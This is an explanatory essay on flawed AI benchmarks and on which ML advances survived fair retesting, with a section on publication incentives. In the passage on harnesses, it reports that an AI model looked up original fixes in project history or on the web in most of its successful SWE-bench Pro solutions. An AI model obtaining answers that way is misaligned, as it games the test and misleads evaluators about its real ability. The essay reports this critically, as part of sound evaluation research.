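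OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later version. When a model solves a task that nobody could solve from the description alone, that is therefore rough evidence that it remembers the solution.

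### Two audits of programming tests

Such tasks were common among the ones models failed. OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems, 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too strict (35.5%).** Some tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix under another name failed.
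- **Tests of undescribed features (18.8%).** One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had repaired at the same time.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and faults in the test accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. The audit appeared 18 months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, which had itself followed a review meant to remove such faults. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

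OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. Less than five months later, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken lies between the two results. It may be too low, because nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely.

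The best models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on this test in eight months, which would be impossible if all the broken tasks were unsolvable. Some of the broken tasks were too easy, and the engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of tasks checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Overly strict tests lower scores and lax ones raise them, so subtracting 30% from a score does not correct it. OpenAI published no new scores on the sound tasks alone in either audit, so it is unclear whether removing the broken ones would change the ranking of models. A difference of a few points between the best models is weak evidence that one is better.

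### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take a research mathematician hours or days to solve. A program compares the model's answer with the official one. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the flags, the share rose to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected set of June 2026 contains 338 problems, after Epoch changed 135 and removed 12.

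The earlier estimate was too low by a factor of about eight, and the errors had lasted about a year and a half. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key is hard to notice while models fail almost everything, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like one more failure. When strong models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, reviewers have a reason to check the key. OpenAI's auditors also say that better models have made such faults easier to find.

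Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the problems raised every model's score and left the ranking much the same. The faulty version had understated the models' abilities.

### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which its operators called LMArena in 2025, has no answer key. Since 2023, visitors to its website have typed a question, read the answers of two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from pairwise contests. If the scores of two models are *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, then

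P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer A about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models and found that companies could test many unnamed variants at once and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began to investigate after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models. They asked the operators about this in November 2024 and published their findings the following April.

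Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, just as choosing the best of many tuning runs does. To measure the noise, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that much noise, the top score would be about 21 points too high on average.

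LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this noise. The response's better argument is that the inflation fades as new votes arrive after the company has chosen a variant. If the winning variant collects as many new votes as it had before, an error of 21 points shrinks to about 10. The response estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had claimed a much larger gain based on a simulation, but their paper gives the result as about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

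Luck is a smaller part of the problem than real differences in how much voters like each variant. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The operators think it is good that their site helps companies find their best model. This holds only if the version voters prefer is also better at other things and is the one released to the public.

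Llama 4's leaderboard ranking was wrong by far more than lucky noise could explain. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. That version reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different one. Willison also quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please voters. When the operators added the released version, it ranked around 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Users noticed the substitution within days, because anyone could download the released model and compare its answers.

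Companies with many models on the site also receive more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can improve at Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere.

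The operators promised that when a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would label its scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. They deny favoring large companies and say that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Willison was disappointed that their first reply did not address the main complaint, that companies can discard their lower scores without publishing them. The planned label would reduce the inflation from luck but would not make the discarded scores public.

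### Harnesses and the treatment of copied answers

Two companies' models show how much a score can depend on the conditions of the test when the model stays the same:

| Model | Test | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, maximum reasoning | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, high reasoning | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, reasoning off | 96.7% |
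| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Access to project history and the web | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | No such access | 73.0% |

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small, unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out for itself. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, the ARC Prize organization published OpenAI's results with both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

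The difference between the harnesses was already known, but news reports still mixed their results. The most widely quoted comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, so its lead was still wide but smaller than reported.

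OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers recall being puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they credit with solving an open problem in graph theory. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores. OpenAI's customers can use the same settings, so the higher scores may better reflect what the product can do. But finding out whether one model is better than another requires testing both with the same harness.

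The SWE-bench Pro scores in the table come from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, as reported by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. Cursor's researchers found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes, the model had looked up the original repair in the project's history or on the web. Counting all of these as failures would be too harsh. It would put the model's score at about 32%, but the score fell only to 73.0% when the researchers blocked both sources. If blocking them affected nothing else, the model could have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up by itself.

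Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had dropped SWE-bench Pro because of the copying before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount when it could no longer look up the fixes, so the change did not clearly favor Cursor, which made the measurement.

### Gains on private and corrected tests

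A large part of the recent gains remains despite these faults. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate was 23.3% at the start of the eight months that OpenAI describes. Opus 4.8 Max reached 73.0%, about three times as high, when Cursor blocked copying. Some of its successes may still depend on memorized solutions or lax tests, which Cursor's change did not address.

FrontierMath gives stronger evidence because its problems are mostly unpublished and people have checked the corrected set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part. However, Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems of the main part and has the questions and solutions to all but 50 of them. This access raises doubt about OpenAI's own scores but not about those of competitors without it.

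Signs of progress also appear outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may reflect a greater willingness to disclose AI use, and an acknowledgment does not show that the mathematics is correct. But the mathematicians were not competing on a leaderboard, and developers could not raise the figure by training on a test.

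## Advances that held up when retested

A small minority of advances have held up under the same scrutiny, and most large language models now use several of them. In two large retests of network designs for language models, from 2017 and 2021, most of the newer designs failed to beat a well-trained older one.

### A well-tuned LSTM

Until 2017 the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested it against two successors with better published results. These were the recurrent highway network, which updates its memory several times per word, and NAS, which was found by an automated search through thousands of designs.

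They gave each network the same number of parameters and let a tuning program choose up to seven hyperparameters until further trials brought no improvement. One LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Most of the seven controlled dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the best test results on two text collections for networks of about 24 million parameters (the published LSTM had 28 million):

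| Network | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Retuning helped the LSTM most, lowering its perplexity by 10.7 points and putting it ahead of both successors. Another team, working in parallel, reached 57.3 with a carefully tuned LSTM. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.4 to 0.5, so they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS is only just above that threshold on Penn Treebank but much wider on WikiText-2. The automated search that produced the NAS design had used Penn Treebank, so the design may have overfitted to it.

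On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied. Neither matched the highway network's best published score, most likely because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long. They could not rule out that their set-up favored LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had tuned their own design more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

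### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, processes all the tokens of a text together, using attention to let each token draw information from others in proportion to their estimated relevance. By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but developers of large models had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 variants in a single codebase at Google (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021).

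Each variant started from a Transformer with 223 million parameters. The researchers pretrained it on web text and then fine-tuned it on language understanding, news summaries and factual questions. Separately, they trained it from scratch to translate English into German. They kept the hyperparameters the same for nearly all variants, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly equal. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for the other measures:

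| Change | Pretraining loss | Language understanding | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 27.1 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 74.6 | 18.1 | 26.9 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 14.1 | 23.9 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.3 | 12.7 | 17.0 |

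Most changes did not meaningfully help. Some of the useful ones were small adjustments, such as SwiGLU and its relatives, which multiply together two transformations of the same input, and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling values inside the network. Others helped but added parameters or slowed training. Mixture of experts, for example, stores several alternative sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. The remaining useful changes had been developed in the same program.

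Fixed hyperparameters might have put some methods at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this for one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. After the early part of training, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard Transformer. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two improved on 2.40, and the better one reached 2.27. They also asked the developers of 12 techniques to review the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct, but the rest could still contain errors.

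Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote the study, so independent confirmation matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a small Transformer, an older alternative needed 1.17 times as much computation as SwiGLU to reach the same loss. SwiGLU and RMSNorm are now standard in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, while the Gemma models combine RMSNorm with GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU.

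In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over 12 language tests. Three seeds of the unchanged model had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Relative to that spread, six changes helped, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. With 19 comparisons, however, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 62%. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. HybridNorm, which had the smaller gain, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

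Their conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. Seven other changes that beat the baseline at the smaller size also beat it at 3 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven gaps depend on a single baseline run, which could have scored low by chance, but 0.9 points is more than four times the spread measured at the smaller size. Some of these changes may be real improvements that are too small to confirm with one seed at 1.2 billion parameters.

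### Residual connections

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, started from a puzzle. When they added layers to an image network, it made more errors, even on its training images. In principle this should not happen, because the extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. They therefore added each block's input to its output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*.

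If the best thing a block can do is nothing, it now only has to learn *F*(*x*) = 0. The addition needs no parameters and almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare networks that differed in nothing else. These are their error rates on ImageNet, in percent:

| Depth | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

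Residual connections made no difference to final accuracy in 18-layer networks but cut the error by 3.5 percentage points in 34-layer ones. A combination of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest, in which a server scored the entries on its own test images. Replacing an older network with a 101-layer residual network also raised accuracy at locating objects in photographs by a relative 28%, although some of that gain comes from the greater depth.

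*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) revised the view of what residual connections are good for. It reports that they dramatically sped up the training of Inception image networks, but that a version without them reached roughly the same accuracy. They thus make deep networks easier to train, but some designs train well without them.

Residual networks also turned out to be capable of much higher accuracy than first published. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, without changing the network. Their training procedure raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 75.3% to 80.4%. The standard deviation over 100 seeds was about 0.1 points. Wightman and colleagues also warn that giving two networks the same training procedure does not make a comparison fair, because the best procedure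 for one may not suit the other.

Attempts to replace the residual connection have done poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested four alternatives. One made no clear difference, and the others lowered average accuracy by 0.9, 2.0 and 6.1 points. The test put these methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers did not tune any of them and left out part of one method's original design.

### Batch normalization and its explanation

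Normalization layers rescale the values inside a network to keep them in a steady range. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales values using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. They reported that an image network using it reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. Kaiming He and colleagues, at a different company, used batch normalization in all their networks and said normalization was part of what made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers.

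Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the inputs to later layers as earlier layers learn. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by adding random, constantly changing noise after each normalization layer. The inputs to later layers then shifted more than in a network with no normalization, but the noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than one without it. Santurkar's group proposed that batch normalization instead makes the loss vary more smoothly as the weights change.

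Anyone can test batch normalization by training a network with and without it. To test the explanation that it works by reducing covariate shift, researchers had to reintroduce the shift while keeping batch normalization in place. The explanation was wrong, which didn't matter to engineers who only wanted faster training, but it would have misled a researcher designing a new layer to reduce covariate shift. Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful about the cause of their own result. They argued that vanishing gradients, the usual explanation, were unlikely to be why plain deep networks trained badly, and left the true reason to later research.

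Normalization has changed since. Transformers normalize each token separately, not across the batch. They originally did this after each sub-layer, but developers now do it before. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, this move made a small Transformer 87% more efficient to train, while RMSNorm added 9% over the older formula. HybridNorm, which failed at 3 billion parameters, puts some of the normalization back after the sub-layer.

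### Adam and the Transformer

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the optimizer Adam in 2014 and showed its advantage mainly through training curves on small tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that a small Transformer needed 1.67 times as much computation with SGD as with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and that the ratio stayed about the same as they enlarged the model. SGD was also fragile, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up training with batches of more than 128 examples. Adam's advantage depends on the network, since many of the best LSTMs used SGD or another method. Muon and other recent optimizers have beaten AdamW by modest margins in fair comparisons. In 2018 other researchers found an error in the original proof that Adam converges, and constructed simple problems on which it does not.

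The Transformer's original result, from Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google in 2017, was a BLEU score of 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. A month later Melis and colleagues showed how much a neglected LSTM could gain from tuning, so the obvious worry is that the Transformer's lead came from weak baselines too. Gundlach and colleagues used Melis and colleagues' LSTM recipe as their baseline and improved it further for their data by removing dropout. They trained both kinds of network at many sizes, tuned the learning rates in the same way, and fitted the loss *L* to the computation *C*:

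*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>.

The constant 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. To match the Transformer at a high loss that small models can reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents imply that this ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation.

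The study's largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so its figures for real language models are extrapolations. It estimates that the Transformer's advantage was 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023, but small errors in the exponents would change these estimates considerably. The researchers also note that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well. Even so, the results clearly favor the Transformer, which, unlike the highway network, kept its lead over a tuned LSTM.

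Later refinements brought much less. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes at once, including SwiGLU and the move of the normalization layers, the resulting Transformer was only 1.33 times less efficient. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately gives a factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it.

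### Scaling laws and the 2022 correction

A scaling law predicts how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, training text and computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020. They found that the loss follows a power law, and used it to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation *C* between a larger model and more text. They favored larger models, recommending that the number of parameters *N* grow in proportion to *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the number of training tokens *D* in proportion to *C*<sup>0.27</sup>.

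In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow about equally. Their formula, named after their model Chinchilla, is

*L* = 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup> + 1.69.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations as typical for 2023. With that much computation, the 2020 advice gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the 2022 formula gives the lowest loss at about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, following the 2020 advice takes 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

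Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to small test models, a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training, and a parameter count that left out the embeddings. The original and corrected recommendations nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge above them, so retesting the advice at the original scale would not have revealed the problem.

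The constants in the correction have not been stable either. For the budget above, the formula implies about 64 tokens per parameter, not the 20 of the Chinchilla rule of thumb. The choice matters little, because by the same formula, following the rule of thumb takes only about a tenth more computation. Estimates of how fast the loss falls with computation vary more. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent was 0.154. Another group measured 0.092 to 0.106 on different text and with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093 falls within that range. Several groups have reproduced the power law, but its constants have to be measured again for each new training set-up.

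### What the lasting advances had in common

Lasting advances may have held up because their effects were large compared with the noise, but a large effect rules out luck without ruling out unequal tuning. Residual connections cut the error by 3.5 points, when the spread between seeds is about 0.1. The highway network's published lead over an LSTM of the same size was 13 points of perplexity, about 30 times the spread between seeds, yet it vanished after retuning. The residual networks' gap was stronger evidence because He and colleagues had changed only one thing. Effect size is also an unreliable guide in small experiments, since residual connections gave no gain in accuracy at 18 layers.

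Gains across many tasks are better evidence than a gain on one. Transparent attention was developed for translation, and in Narang and colleagues' tests it raised the translation score slightly, from 26.6 to 26.8, but lowered the language-understanding score by 17 points. SwiGLU and RMSNorm improved every measure. Researchers can test a method on many tasks before it spreads, although this check would have counted against Adam, which had a mixed record on LSTMs.

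Simplicity probably helps a method spread, because more people try it, but it is weaker evidence that the method works. ELU and SeLU were among the easiest changes in Narang and colleagues' study, since each replaces a single function in the Transformer, yet both made the model worse. The Transformer itself held up even though adopting it meant replacing the entire network.

The evidence is mixed on whether lasting advances work without tuning. The Transformer trained poorly until developers moved its normalization layers, and ResNet-50 reached its full accuracy only after six years of improvements to its training recipe. SwiGLU and RMSNorm helped without tuning in a test by Narang and colleagues, but that test kept the settings fixed, so only methods that needed no tuning could succeed.

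The most persuasive evidence these advances share is that people with no stake in them kept using them. Thousands of engineers have trained residual networks and Transformers for their own purposes and would have dropped them if they had not worked. But once a component is widely used, people tend to tune everything else around it, which makes it harder to replace because a rival has to beat a set-up built for the existing component. Long use is therefore good evidence that a method works, but weaker evidence that it is the best one available.

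Survivorship bias weakens all of these inferences, because the advances discussed here were chosen for having lasted. Testing whether their features predict success would require a list of all the methods that shared those features. The two Transformer retests come closest to such a list, but neither tested a random sample. Good methods may also have disappeared after an unfair test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher with a modest budget would discard them. Attention residuals, a replacement for residual connections that lowered the score by 6.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' test, might be such a case. The developers of the Kimi models reported benefits from the method in a much larger model, but few outsiders can afford the training runs that would show whether scale explains the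 difference.

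## Publication incentives and the difficulty of checking

Researchers offer two explanations for why so many gains in capabilities research disappear when rechecked. The first is that conferences and employers reward new methods that beat old ones, and hardly anyone builds a career on tuning somebody else's baseline. The second is that a fair comparison depends on so many choices of code, data and settings that even careful people get it wrong.

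If publication incentives cause irreproducible results, errors should favor the authors' own method, and anyone who wants to check a result should be able to, even if few people try. If the cause is that results are hard to check, even honest and motivated checkers should fail or contradict each other, and some errors should work against the people who make them.

Published errors can all favor the authors even when nobody cheats and the errors themselves have no bias. Suppose that 100 teams each test a method that is no better than the baseline, and that a bug or a missed setting shifts each comparison by a random amount in a random direction. About 50 teams see a gain and publish it, while the other 50 drop the idea or keep looking for what went wrong. One-sided errors therefore show that researchers select results before publishing, but they do not show whether checking was easy.

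### Neural networks against standard equation solvers

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use neural networks to solve partial differential equations from fluid mechanics and related fields, and counts the unfair comparisons in them. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in each cell. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on a solver's output can produce an approximate answer faster, and many papers claim large speedups.

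McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. Without the first rule, a researcher could time the same solver on a fine grid and a coarse grid and report a hundredfold speedup that came only from using the coarser grid.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared speeds, and 76 of these claimed to beat a standard solver. Sixty of those 76 used a weak baseline, 2 possibly did, and 14 seemed fair. The true number of weak baselines may be higher, because McGreivy and Hakim marked a fairness rule as satisfied when they were unsure. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

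They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver turned out to be better than the neural network. These are five of the ten:

| Equation | Citations by July 2023 | Published result for the network | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Transport in one dimension | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
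| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation in one dimension | 12 | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Of the 60 papers with weak baselines in McGreivy and Hakim's table, 41 broke the accuracy rule, 25 broke the efficiency rule and 6 broke both. The accuracy rule is easy to follow, because researchers already have a solver and only need to run it on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim attribute violations of it mainly to the many choices researchers make while writing a paper, combined with a preference for positive results. The efficiency rule is harder to follow because it takes expertise. McGreivy and Hakim write that even people who have developed solvers for years find it hard to predict which one will be fastest on a given equation, and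 that machine learning researchers often lack this background. About two thirds of the weak baselines therefore involve a mistake that was easy to avoid, though some researchers may not have known about it.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing negative results. In a random sample of papers in this area, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative findings. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive findings and none mentioned only negative ones. They also sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 7 of the 60 reported the difference in speed anywhere, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a speedup put it in the abstract. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the 76 included only papers that reported a speed comparison. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased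 reporting but no proof.

### What reviewers reward

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how reviewing can lead papers to misattribute their gains. Reviewers prize technical novelty, so authors present a complicated new design even when the gain came from tuning. They often skip ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Reviewers may also accept a flawed paper with strong scores because rejecting it does not guarantee that anyone will fix the flaws before the next conference. Press coverage and investors, who sometimes fund a startup based on a single paper, add to the pressure. The paper presents these causes as speculation.

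*Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 workshop paper by D. Sculley and colleagues, warns of badly tuned baselines and missing ablations. The title refers to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Publication incentives can also disadvantage researchers who do careful work. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) write that in their experience simple methods are increasingly hard to publish even when they beat the best existing ones, because reviewers complain of a lack of novelty. They add that a paper with a very high score and no code can keep later methods from being published, since reviewers expect new work to exceed a score that nobody can verify.

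Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts defended the current system. The 2012 paper that started the boom in deep learning for images introduced several techniques without ablations, some of which later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations may not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this case but reply that better practice often needs "only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing".

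They also mention the field's rapid growth since about 2012, which has left fewer experienced reviewers per paper. Growth cannot be the whole cause, because the problem is older. They cite a 2009 study of information retrieval, the research behind search engines, which found that papers kept comparing against the same weak baselines and that their many improvements did not add up to a meaningful gain.

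### Rebuilding 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) provides the best evidence on how difficult it is to check published results. Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, from their text, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For speedups, he required only the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speedup was enough to confirm a claim of 700-fold. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

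Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them were related to success. Ten were, including these:

- **Readability.** This had the strongest relationship, and he reproduced every paper in the top category. However, he measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, which comes close to measuring the difficulty of reproduction itself.
- **Stated hyperparameters.** He succeeded more often when authors gave their settings or explained how they chose them.
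- **Equations.** Papers with more equations per page were harder to reproduce. Lipton recalls that an experienced colleague once told him to add equations to a paper, because reviewers tend to be impressed by them.
- **Computing needs.** He never reproduced a paper that required a computer cluster, although he had access to one.
- **Replies from authors.** He wrote to the authors of 50 papers. When they replied, he reproduced 22 of 26 papers, and when they did not, 1 of 24.

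The difference in the last item is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that the replies caused the success. Authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to answer, and a reply may have encouraged Raff to keep trying. He did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he blames unclear notation and missing steps and settings. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

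Raff, a motivated and honest checker, failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers, as we would expect if checking is difficult. But much of the difficulty came from information that authors had left out and could easily have supplied. His sample was also not random. He chose papers out of personal interest, often for a software library he was writing, and a person with other skills might have succeeded on different ones. He found no trend in reproducibility by year of publication and no difference between venues.

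His success rate is also a poor measure of how many gains were false. A paper that compares a new method with a badly tuned baseline can be easy to reproduce, since anyone who follows its instructions will get the same unfair comparison. A failed reproduction may only mean that the paper was badly written.

### The cost of a fair comparison

Checking a group of existing methods takes more computing than proposing a new one. Lucic and colleagues' comparison of eight image generators took 4,800 training runs. A team that proposed one new generator, tested it just as carefully and copied the other scores from earlier papers would need 600. That team could report a new method, while Lucic and colleagues mostly found that the existing ones were hard to tell apart. The first AlgoPerf competition, which compared optimizers, used the equivalent of about 45 years of computing on a single graphics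 processor.

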